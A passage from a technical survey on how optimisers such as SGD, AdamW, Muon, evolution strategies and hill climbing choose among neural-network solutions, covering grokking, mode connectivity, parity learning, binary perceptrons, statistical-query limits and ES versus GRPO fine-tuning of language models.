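The posterior in such tests is also uncertain. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence proofs for Langevin samplers make assumptions that fail even for linear networks with several layers. They found that samplers could still give useful local information in models with up to about 100 million weights. To estimate λ, one runs the sampler near a solution at a raised temperature and multiplies the average rise in loss by n/ln n. With n = 50,000 examples and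 an average rise of 0.01, the estimate is about 46.

### Grokking

In grokking, training lingers in a poor region. For example, a network trained on part of the addition table modulo 53 might soon fit its training examples but do badly on the rest, then improve abruptly after much more training. The dataset, and therefore the posterior, stays the same throughout, so grokking is not the switch between A and B that comes from adding data.

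Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to settle into a crystal. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises their main finding as being that generalising solutions fill much more volume than memorising ones, but AdamW stays among the memorising ones for a long time. Given enough time, guess and check would therefore usually find a network that generalises on such a task, while a network trained by gradient descent can generalise poorly for thousands of steps. An optimiser based on the Wang-Landau method, which steers away from states it has visited often, removed the delay. The volume hypothesis can therefore describe the landscape correctly but mispredict whether a network generalises when training stops.

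Fan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In modular arithmetic, local volume fell steadily between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while test accuracy rose sharply. But they measured the region around one solution, whereas Yang and colleagues considered the total volume of all solutions of a given kind. That total can be large even if it is made up of many small regions. The steady fall also counts against the idea that grokking is a long wait for a lucky jump into a larger basin.

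A basin with a smaller learning coefficient λ can still have less volume at a fixed threshold ε. Suppose one basin has volume ε² and another has volume ε/1,000, so their learning coefficients are 2 and 1. The second basin is ten times smaller at ε = 0.01 but ten times larger at ε = 0.0001.

Cullen and colleagues estimated λ during grokking in a two-layer network, using only the training data and averaging over 100 runs. The estimate rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new examples improved. The average curvature followed a similar course until the network had generalised, then began to rise while λ continued to fall. They interpret this to mean that the network became simpler but sharper in the directions that still affected its output.

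They see grokking as a move from a memorising basin with a higher λ to a generalising basin with a lower one. Their estimates support this, but their exact formulas do not. For the network in the main experiment, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for a memorising solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalising one. These values aren't comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out many of the weights. Even if λ does drop, that would not show that the drop caused the move.

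### Paths between solutions

Low-loss paths often connect solutions that look far apart, although the discussion so far has treated basins as separate. Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. The barrier on a path is the most that the loss rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends.

Separately trained networks usually have a barrier between them, but the numbering of their units may be the only reason. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU units, where the first receives x₁ and the second x₂. Halfway between this network and a copy with its units swapped, both units receive (x₁ + x₂)/2. On the input (1, −1), the network and its copy output 1, but the halfway network outputs 0. When researchers renumber the units of one network to match the other before interpolating, the barrier often shrinks or disappears.

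The presence or absence of a loss barrier between two networks does not show whether they compute the same function. In the earlier example where every pair with a + b = 2 fits the data, a straight line of perfect fits connects any two solutions, however much their predictions on new inputs differ. A low-loss path shows only that one network can be gradually changed into the other while the loss stays low on the data used to measure it. To learn about behavior on other inputs or the internal computation, one has to measure those along the path as well.

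If all the solutions belong to one connected basin, as they do here, the basin's volume cannot explain which of them SGD will return.

The optimiser can affect how solutions connect. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with Muon. When AdamW with weight decay converges, the size of each weight must be below a certain limit. Muon instead limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. For two-layer ReLU networks that are wide enough, the paper proves that the perfect fits within AdamW's limit form a connected set, and so do those within Muon's. The proof merges units that respond to the same training examples, which frees units for a path to another solution. Whether the AdamW and Muon sets overlap depends on the weight decay, but in a wide enough network zero-loss paths connect them either way.

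In a narrow network, the optimisers can end in separate basins. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset whose inputs come in opposite pairs, x and −x, with no target equal to zero. A ReLU unit without a constant term responds to at most one input in each pair, so a network with two units needs one for each. To switch from one input to the other, a unit must pass through a point where it responds to neither, and the network then wrongly outputs zero for at least one of them. For some such datasets and weight-decay settings, AdamW and Muon settle on different assignments of units to inputs, and every path between their solutions has a loss of at least ½ somewhere, so no single posterior could match both optimisers.

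They also trained small GPT-2-type language models with about 30 or 50 million weights. Straight lines between two aligned networks trained with the same optimiser had average barriers of 0.18 to 0.45, depending on the optimiser and dataset. Adding one bend to the path, at a point found by training, reduced the barrier to 0.06 or less.

Low-loss paths also connected AdamW networks to Muon networks. Along one path, the validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, but the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of directions it uses strongly, rose from 61 to 140. On text from other datasets, networks partway along such paths had a lower loss than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The networks on a path therefore had nearly the same loss on familiar text but differed in their weights and in how they handled unfamiliar text.

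SGD may rarely travel along such a path. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) found in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that curvature rises along low-loss paths away from the solutions at the ends. Noise then tends to drive the weights back towards the ends, where the valley is wider, even if the loss along the path is almost flat. The same effect pulls the weights towards the origin in the a²b² example. Training can therefore stay near one solution for a very long time even when no loss barrier separates it from another.

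## Solutions that step-by-step search can and cannot reach

A method that moves in small steps can miss a solution that guess and check would almost certainly find, and it can find solutions so rare that guess and check would almost never find them. Both can be proved for simple tasks. But a theorem about what evolution can learn does carry over to one kind of gradient descent.

### A hidden subset of bits

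In the parity task, each input is a random string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even.

Fifty bits have 2⁵⁰ subsets, or about 10¹⁵. A wrong subset gives the right label on exactly half of all inputs, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 60 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets remaining is about 0.001. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers exactly these rules therefore needs little more than 50 examples. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the right subset quickly, but this method fails if some labels are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions an algorithm for noisy parity that is faster than exponential but still far from practical for long strings.

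Guess and check over the weights of a neural network would also learn parity, given enough time. For 50 bits, a network with 50 hidden ReLU units and whole-number weights between −50 and 50 can compute any parity rule. Such a network has 2,601 weights with 101 possible values each, so ln(1/p) is at most about 12,000. The basic guarantee for guess and check then applies from about 240,000 examples for an error of 5%. But finding such a network could take around 10⁵²⁰⁰ guesses.

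Gradient descent fails for a different reason, which *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) explains. Suppose the label h(x) is +1 for even parity and −1 for odd, f is the network's output, and gⱼ is the slope of that output with respect to weight j. With squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to weight j is the average of (f − h)·gⱼ over all inputs. The hidden subset affects this slope only through the average of h·gⱼ, which is the correlation between the parity and gⱼ.

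Any two different parities have zero correlation, because their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which is +1 and −1 equally often. The 2ᵈ parities therefore behave like 2ᵈ perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all of them add up to at most the average of gⱼ². For a randomly chosen subset, the expected squared correlation is at most that average divided by 2ᵈ. Summed over all the weights, the expected squared correlations are at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient.

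For 50 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset therefore has a typical size of at most G/2²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ G. An average over B examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so it takes about 10¹⁵ examples to make the error that small. Partly correct rules don't guide the search either, because a rule that includes 24 of the 25 relevant bits is right half the time, the same as a rule that includes none of them.

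The limit applies to every architecture, so a wider or deeper network does not help. In an experiment with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, accuracy stayed at chance for strings of about 30 bits. Because the argument averages over subsets, it establishes little about any particular one. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) gives the separate proof needed to show that a fixed parity can be hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

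A large enough network can still memorise the training labels and do no better than chance on new inputs. While this is possible, the ratio of SGD's probability of reaching a bad solution to the posterior probability of one can grow exponentially with the number of examples, so the guarantee for guess and check does not necessarily apply to SGD.

### When only a few bits matter

Gradient training does much better when the hidden subset is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. Given a suitable learning rate, each of their 15 main network designs learned the rule perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. Training worked even with batches of a single example.

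One example is a network with one ReLU unit and five inputs, each +1 or −1. All five weights start at 1, the label is the product of two of the inputs, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average of label times output. The first step, averaged over all inputs, raises the weights on those two inputs by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16.

The difference arises because the slope for input i depends on how the label times xᵢ correlates with the majority, meaning the sign that most inputs share. If i is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that input and leaves a single other input. If i is irrelevant, the result is a product of three inputs. The majority has a correlation of 3/8 with a single input and −1/8 with a product of three, and the ReLU unit halves both numbers.

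With n inputs of which k matter, this gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. Ignoring constants, that is 27,000 examples when four of 30 bits matter. An ideal learner that knew k would need only about 25, because it would have to choose among only 27,405 possible subsets. SGD therefore needs much more data than an ideal learner here, but it is far faster than guessing weights. The chance that a randomly drawn network has any noticeable correlation with the target shrinks exponentially with n, so we could not predict from the volume of good solutions that SGD would find one.

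Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that SGD wanders at random until it hits the answer, even though the error stays near 50% for most of training and then drops abruptly. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other single try, but none of a million SGD runs succeeded early. The time SGD took depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples it drew. Widening the network should speed up a random search, as adding searchers would, but beyond a certain width it made little difference. Measurements of the weights also showed steady movement while the error was still near 50%.

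Their proof for ordinary ReLU networks covers only special starting weights and very large batches, of order nᵏ, for which a single step is enough to identify the subset. For small batches, they prove the result only for an idealised architecture. They also point out that a narrow network with a fixed tangent kernel cannot fit all of these rules, so training has to change the network's internal features.

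### Rare solutions that simple algorithms find

The binary perceptron is a single unit with n weights, each +1 or −1, that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. In the basic version of the task, it must store m random patterns, each with a random output. Solutions exist until m reaches about 0.833n, so 1,000 weights can store about 833 patterns.

Physicists have long predicted that nearly all of these solutions are isolated, with no other solution nearby. Gong and Li (2026) proved this in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* for every positive ratio of patterns to weights. Earlier proofs covered only a symmetric variant of the model. Getting from a typical solution to any other requires flipping at least a fixed fraction of all the weights.

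The reason is that a typical solution gets about √n of the patterns only just right, and flipping any one weight has a fair chance of breaking each of them. Suppose there are a million weights and 1,000 such patterns, and a flip breaks each pattern with a probability of 10%. A given flip then leaves all 1,000 correct with a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁶, and there are only a million single flips to try. Flipping more weights at once gives more combinations, but each is even less likely to work.

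Even so, some simple algorithms that improve the weights little by little do find solutions. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) describe several that can store between 0.69n and 0.75n patterns in a time that grows almost in proportion to n. Starting from one of the solutions these algorithms found, they flipped weights one at a time and could move far from it without losing a single pattern. The algorithms had found solutions in large, dense clusters that hold an exponentially small share of all solutions. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the analysis to weights with more than two levels and reached the same result.

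These results came from simulations and from statistical physics methods that are not fully rigorous. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, then proved that when there are few patterns per weight, a connected cluster of solutions stretches across almost the whole space of weight settings. They also gave an algorithm that finds it in time proportional to n². The algorithm sets most of the weights arbitrarily and the rest in blocks. For each block, it takes the patterns that are furthest from being stored and sets each weight by a vote among them. For the original model, they could only conjecture that the cluster is rare. This follows from Gong and Li's theorem that nearly all solutions have no neighbour, since every solution in the cluster has one.

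Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, largely rule out the possibility that the algorithms were finding a few easy isolated solutions. Their result covers stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly. If such an algorithm nearly always solves the task, it almost never ends at an isolated solution. A slight change in the patterns can destroy an isolated solution and leave no other nearby, and a stable algorithm can't reliably move to a distant one. They expect several known algorithms to be stable, but among those with a proven success rate, they have confirmed it for only one. That algorithm works only up to 0.005n patterns. The best proven method reaches 0.1n, which is still far fewer than algorithms handle in simulations.

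With random outputs there is no rule to learn, so Baldassi and colleagues also studied a version in which a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the outputs. The solutions that simple algorithms found made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions, which are what a single draw from the Bayesian posterior usually gives. Predicting the algorithms' error from typical solutions would therefore overestimate it in this model. Averaging the predictions of all solutions, as a full Bayesian learner does, gave the lowest error.

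They saw something similar in a multilayer binary network that had learned MNIST perfectly. Test accuracy fell as they moved at random from the trained network to other perfect solutions. This may help explain why Pakman and colleagues' typical binary networks did worse than trained ones, although those experiments did not measure how densely the solutions were packed.

It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary networks, because the perceptron algorithms are not SGD and ordinary networks do not have binary weights. In *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021) report that wide minima also coexist with exponentially more numerous narrow ones in shallow networks with continuous weights. With continuous weights, however, the wide minima do not necessarily occupy less total volume just because there are fewer of them. They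 also tested two versions of SGD designed to seek regions with many good solutions, and these improved the accuracy of several modern image networks.

### Poor solutions from bad starting points

SGD can also end at unusually bad solutions if it starts from a bad point. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained image networks on copies of the training images with random labels, then switched to the correct labels and trained until the networks fitted those. The table shows test accuracy for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR10. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

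| Training method | Start from random weights | Start from weights that fit random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With the penalty and altered copies | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD moved only about a fifth as far from the bad start as from random weights, relative to the size of the weights. It changed the network just enough to fit the correct labels. Any bias plain SGD has toward good solutions was too weak to undo the effects of memorising random labels.

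Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought. The table supports this for bad starting points. But from random weights, plain SGD reached 84.8% without any regularisation, so regularisation is not necessary for reasonable generalisation. It is also hard to explain the momentum result by regularisation, since momentum adds no penalty to the loss. A momentum setting of 0.9 makes the weights move about ten times as far along a steady slope, so larger effective steps may have helped SGD escape the bad starting points. Liu and colleagues accept that unusual learning rates could have a similar effect.

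The architecture, training images and correct labels were the same for both starting points, so the posterior for a given prior was also the same. The experiment shows that a claim about which solutions SGD finds has to specify the distribution of starting weights. The bad solutions could still be extremely rare by volume, since SGD started right next to them.

### What evolution and gradient descent can both learn

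In a statistical query, the learner requests the average of some function φ(x, y) over all inputs x and their labels y, where φ lies between −1 and 1. The learner never sees individual examples, and the answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. A correlational query is the special case φ(x)·y, which measures how well a chosen function of the input agrees with the label.

Leslie Valiant used related ideas to ask what evolution can learn. In Valiant's model, an organism computes some function of its surroundings, and its performance is the correlation between that function and an ideal one. In every generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants. Selection favours those that perform noticeably better or, if none does, picks among those that perform about the same. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if such a process can reach high performance in a number of generations that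 grows only polynomially with problem size.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when it can be learned efficiently from correlational queries, as *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) recounts. Any evolvable class can be learned this way because selection uses only each variant's performance, which is its correlation with the target, and a learner could get the same information from correlational queries. For the converse, Feldman designed mutations that carry out the queries, so that the surviving variants reveal the answers. His later paper, *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), explains that with some other performance measures, such as squared error, evolution can learn anything that can be learned from general statistical queries.

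Gradient descent on squared error fits into the same framework. Let the loss be the average of ½(f(x) − y)² over all inputs, and let gⱼ(x) again be the slope of the output with respect to weight j. Then

slope of the loss = average of f(x)·gⱼ(x) − average of y·gⱼ(x).

The first average doesn't involve the labels, so a learner that knows the distribution of inputs can compute it without any queries. If gⱼ never exceeds G in size, the second average is G times the answer to a correlational query with φ = gⱼ/G. Suppose gradient descent still works when every slope is off by an arbitrary error of up to ε. Then a query with tolerance ε/G gives a good enough slope, and a learner can reproduce a whole run of T steps on p weights with T·p queries.

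Feldman's theorem implies that anything gradient descent can learn in this way is also evolvable, provided T, p and G/ε grow only polynomially. If the labels are +1 or −1, this also holds for losses other than squared error. Any function of such a label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, so the slopes of these losses also reduce to correlational queries.

The theorem therefore implies that noisy full-batch gradient descent, like evolution, cannot learn parity efficiently. The squared correlations of φ with all the parities add up to at most one, so at most 1/τ² parities can change a query's answer by more than its tolerance τ. If τ is 0.001, each query tests at most a million of the 10¹⁵ parities on 50 bits, and testing them all takes about a billion queries.

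The equivalence is much looser than Whitelam and colleagues' result that hill climbing with tiny mutations follows a noisy gradient. It ignores polynomial differences in speed, which can be enormous in practice. It guarantees that some evolutionary process can learn a given class, but the mutations may have to be designed for that class. It also doesn't guarantee that evolution and gradient descent will find the same function when several fit the data.

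### Why small batches escape the limit

The argument requires the gradient to be close to an average over all inputs. A gradient from a single example is not close to this average because it depends on that example's input and label. A suitable network can store this information in its weights.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) used this to prove that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network's starting weights set up circuits that run the other algorithm, and the SGD steps supply those circuits with data. For 50-bit parity, the network could collect about 60 examples and then use Gaussian elimination. The starting weights do not depend on which subset is hidden.

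Larger batches can also escape the limits of statistical queries if the gradient is precise enough. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) considers slopes between −1 and 1, rounded to multiples of ρ, with a fresh batch of b examples at each step. If b is less than 1/(8ρ), SGD on a specially built network can again imitate any learning algorithm that uses examples. If b exceeds 1/ρ² by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and weights, SGD can do no more than statistical queries. With ρ = 0.01, batches of up to 12 examples escape the limits, and batches many times larger than 10,000 do not. With ρ = 1/65,536 (16 bits after the binary point), any batch of fewer than 8,192 examples escapes them.

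A precise average can reveal a single example. Suppose a batch has 100 examples and the network computes the fraction that start with the bit 1. The true fraction is a multiple of 0.01, so an answer that is off by less than 0.005 gives the exact count. Next, the learner can measure the fraction that match longer and longer opening sequences, using a new batch each time, until exactly one example in the batch matches. It can then read off the remaining bits of that example. Noise larger than 0.005 would hide the individual example and leave only the average.

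These constructions don't make parity easy for an ordinary network, because they need carefully designed starting weights. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that networks with random starting weights fail on such targets even with single examples and no added noise. Their result means only that any proof of a general limit on SGD must assume something about the network, the batch size or the precision.

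A more ordinary way to get past correlational queries is to use the same batch twice. The first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on the labels y, so the slope at the second step contains terms in y². *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) explains that such terms can speed up learning when the labels are continuous numbers. They don't help with parity, where y² is always 1.

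## Evolution strategies compared with gradient training

Feldman's theorem guarantees that some evolutionary process can learn whatever noisy gradient descent can, but the mutations may have to be designed for the task. Evolution strategies (ES) and hill climbing use plain random noise, yet on average both follow a gradient. In experiments on large language models, ES and a gradient method reached similar accuracy but produced very different weights.

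### Why scoring noisy copies gives a slope

Take a model with one weight w and a reward J(w), which ES tries to raise. ES makes copies with weights w + σε, where ε is a standard normal number and σ is the size of the noise. The average reward of the copies is a blurred version of J:

J_σ(w) = average of J(w + σε).

A copy lands at position u with a density proportional to e^(−(u − w)²/2σ²). If w moves slightly to the right, positions to its right become more likely and positions to its left less likely. The density at u changes at a relative rate of (u − w)/σ², which is ε/σ. The slope of the blurred reward is therefore

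average of J(w + σε) · ε/σ.

This formula contains only scores and noise, so ES can estimate its value without calculus. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula also holds for each weight of a large network.

The method works even where J has no slope. Suppose the reward is 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. At w = −1 the slope of J is zero, so gradient ascent can't change w. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies have positive w and get the reward, and the formula gives a slope of 0.24. Rewards for language models are often of this kind, because an answer is either right or wrong.

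Blurring also changes what ES is looking for. If ES minimises a loss L with a small σ, the blurred loss is approximately

L + (σ²/2) · (the sum of the curvatures for all the weights),

so ES avoids sharp places. The penalty that Barrett and Dherin found for finite gradient steps is zero at every exact solution, but this one is not. In the earlier model a·b·x, with x = 1 and y = 1, the blurred loss is exactly

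½(ab − 1)² + ½σ²(a² + b²) + a constant,

which is the original loss plus weight decay. Gradient descent with tiny steps stops at the first solution it reaches, such as (3.02, 0.33). ES with a small σ would continue along the curve of solutions until both weights were close to 1. So even with an unlimited population, ES doesn't have quite the same implicit bias as gradient descent.

According to Qiu and colleagues, Lehman and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2018. They trained networks of nearly 167,000 weights, some with ES and others with a method that estimates the slope at a single point. The ES networks were more robust to random changes in their weights.

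### Keeping the mutations that do no harm

Suppose hill climbing mutates every weight with normal noise of size σ. If the mutations are small enough, the loss changes in proportion to the movement along its slope. Half of all mutations go uphill, and hill climbing rejects them. The others go downhill, and if we count each rejected attempt as a move of zero, the average downhill move is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ per attempt. In every perpendicular direction, moves to either side are equally likely and cancel out. The average move is therefore

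−(σ/√(2π)) · ∇L/|∇L|,

and the noise around it has a variance of σ²/2 for each weight. This is Whitelam and colleagues' result that hill climbing approximates noisy gradient descent, with steps whose average length doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

They also analysed a rule that sometimes accepts harmful mutations. If a mutation raises the loss by Δ, the rule keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature. For small mutations, the average move is then −(σ²/2T)·∇L, with a noise variance of σ². This is Langevin dynamics with a step size of σ²/2T. Given enough time, the probability density of the weights becomes proportional to e^(−L/T), even if the mutations are large.

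A learner that only mutates and selects can be a true Bayesian sampler. Its final distribution is the posterior if L is the total cost C from the discussion of Langevin dynamics and T is 1. Ordinary SGD does not sample from the posterior because its noise is uneven, and strict hill climbing does not because it can get stuck in a local minimum.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the correspondence on three networks that learned a sine curve. They trained two of the networks by strict hill climbing with small mutations, one with 90 weights and one with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers. In both, the average weights over many runs closely followed gradient descent. On the third network, which had a single hidden layer of 256 units, they allowed harmful mutations. Single runs then looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs still resembled it.

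They infer that the evolved networks will generalise as gradient-trained ones do. This inference is safe only when the noise is small, because in practice people use the network from a single run, not the average of 1,000 runs. In the network with 7,489 weights, the noise in one attempt has a length of about 61σ, while the average move is 0.4σ. If the gradient kept its direction, the average moves would take about 24,000 attempts to add up to more than the accumulated noise.

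### Where the correspondence fails

The derivation assumes that hill climbing keeps half of all mutations. This fails for large mutations because the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is ½|w|², where w is the vector of the network's 10,000 weights, and w is at a distance of 1 from the minimum. Hill climbing keeps 48% of mutations of size 0.00001 per weight, 31% at size 0.0001, and only about 3 in 10 million at size 0.001. The slope is weaker closer to the minimum, so mutations have to be even smaller there.

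Recombination breaks the correspondence with gradient descent in a different way. The earlier network adds two ReLU units, one receiving x₁ and the other x₂, and a copy with the units swapped computes the same function. If these two networks are the parents, a child that inherits its first unit from one and its second from the other may have two units that receive x₁ and none that receives x₂. A small gradient descent step would not produce such a large change. Whitelam and colleagues therefore exclude methods in which members of a population interact, as well as those that change the network's architecture.

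ES gets a very noisy estimate of the slope when its population is small. If it uses N copies to estimate the slope for d weights, and N is much smaller than d, the cosine between the estimate and the true slope is typically about √(N/d). A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For 30 copies and 4 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00009, so each step is almost at a right angle to the true slope.

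Gradients also take less computation. Computing the gradient for every weight takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network once, so running 30 noisy copies takes about as much as computing ten exact gradients on the same examples. ES does save memory, because it doesn't have to store the intermediate values that a gradient calculation needs. It can also regenerate each copy's noise from a single random seed, so the copies can run on separate machines that exchange little more than scores.

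### From 10,000 copies to 30

For years, researchers assumed that evolution strategies (ES) could not handle very large networks. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that ES could compete with reinforcement learning on games and control tasks. In the same year, Zhang, Clune and Stanley trained an image network with about three million weights and found that ES could approximate SGD's performance if the population was large enough. Qiu and colleagues, who recount this history, report that such work used populations of 10,000 or more.

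Their own experiments with 30 copies used language models of up to 8 billion weights. The main task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then follows a gradient that makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. ES scored higher than both on all seven models. On the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested, ES raised accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of the two gradient methods reached 55.1%.

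The size of this win depends on the baseline. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same ES code but a different implementation of GRPO. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, the two groups' ES results were close, at 16.8% and 15.2%, but GRPO reached 14.5% in the original experiment and 37.6% in the new one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO's accuracy rose from 14.8% to 56.4%, slightly ahead of ES. In seven of Abdi and colleagues' eight comparisons, the methods were within about four points, and GRPO usually led. By March 2026, Qiu and colleagues were making the more modest claim that ES is competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics.

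### Similar accuracy with different weights

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, by Hoy, Wang and Pan, compares the weights as well as the scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on 200 examples for each of four tasks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The table shows test accuracy when they trained a fresh model on each task.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
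|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

With 100 steps, ES did slightly better than GRPO on three tasks and clearly worse on the fourth, chemistry. With 300 steps, it did better on all four. But Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 steps of ES took 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 steps took 11 times as much. The results therefore show that ES can match GRPO's accuracy, but not that it is as efficient.

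They also trained a model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured how far the weights had moved from their original values, as a straight-line distance over all 4 billion weights.

| After training on | ES distance | GRPO distance | Random-walk formula for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 86.6 |
| + mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 122.5 |
| + chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 150.0 |
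| + BoolQ | 173.0 | 1.84 | 173.2 |

ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them. The cosine similarity between the two weight changes was 0.0001 to 0.0003.

Even so, at the three points tested on the straight line between the final ES and GRPO models, accuracy stayed close to or above a weighted average of the two models' accuracies. As with other low-loss paths, this doesn't show that the two models work the same way.

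For the gradient side of this comparison, Hoy and colleagues ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with AdamW rather than plain SGD, and lowered the learning rate steadily to zero. They kept the ES step size constant, but this difference in schedule explains little of the gap in distance. If the ES steps had also shrunk steadily to zero, the ES random walk would have been shorter by a factor of √3, about 50 instead of 87 after the first task. How far plain SGD would have moved is unknown.

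### The distance ES would travel without learning anything

The last column of the table comes from a formula for ES on a completely flat reward. In each step, ES gives copy i a score Zᵢ, rescaled so that the N scores have mean 0 and variance 1. It then changes the weights by

(α/N) · (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where α is the step size and εᵢ is the noise in copy i. If the reward is flat, the scores are pure chance and have nothing to do with the noise. Each weight then changes by a normal random number with variance (α²/N²) · (Z₁² + … + Z_N²). The rescaling makes the sum of squares equal to N, so the variance is α²/N. Over d weights, the expected squared length of one step is α²d/N. Successive steps are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up, and after T steps the expected squared distance is

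α²Td/N.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With T = 100 and d = 4 billion, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. The measured distance was 87.3. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it matches the later distances just as closely. In a separate run of 500 steps, the squared distance grew almost perfectly in proportion to the number of steps, at 96% of the predicted rate. For a Llama model, the rate was 102% of the prediction.

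An ES run with random numbers as rewards would therefore have moved the weights about as far as one that learned all four tasks. The distance depends mostly on the settings, so it shows almost nothing about what the model learned.

We can rewrite the formula to see what a shorter walk would cost. If the slope stays the same, the useful movement is proportional to αT, and the squared random distance is

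(αT)² · d/(NT),

where NT is the total number of copies scored. For the same useful movement, halving the random distance takes four times as many copies, whether they come from a larger population or from more and smaller steps. With the step size and number of steps unchanged, ES would need a population of about 225,000 to stay as close to the original weights as GRPO did on Countdown.

Hoy and colleagues describe the change under ES as a task-relevant part, like that of gradient descent, plus a random walk. The measured angles complicate this account. If the task-relevant part were the same as GRPO's whole change, the cosine between the ES and GRPO changes after training on Countdown would be about 1/87, or 0.011, but it was 0.0001. Along GRPO's direction, ES moved only about 1% as far as GRPO did, though about six times as far as a random walk typically would. So either ES solved the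 task through mostly different changes, or most of GRPO's movement was irrelevant to the task. AdamW could produce irrelevant movement because it enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients.

### Forgetting

A direction in weight space can be flat for the training task and still affect the model's other abilities. ES scores its copies only on the training task, so nothing stops the random walk from damaging those abilities. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

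ES also affected the model's performance on tasks it had not yet been trained on, sometimes for the better. For example, chemistry accuracy rose from about 63% to 69% before any chemistry training. Hoy and colleagues measured these side effects by dividing the change in the model's outputs on other tasks by the change on the current task at each stage. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but it varied so much across three ES runs that the difference is uncertain.

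In a single run with a Llama model, ES more clearly damaged performance on an earlier task. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% just after training on it to 20.3% at the end of the sequence with ES, but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO. The Qwen model also lost much of what it had learned earlier when each ES stage lasted 300 steps instead of 100.

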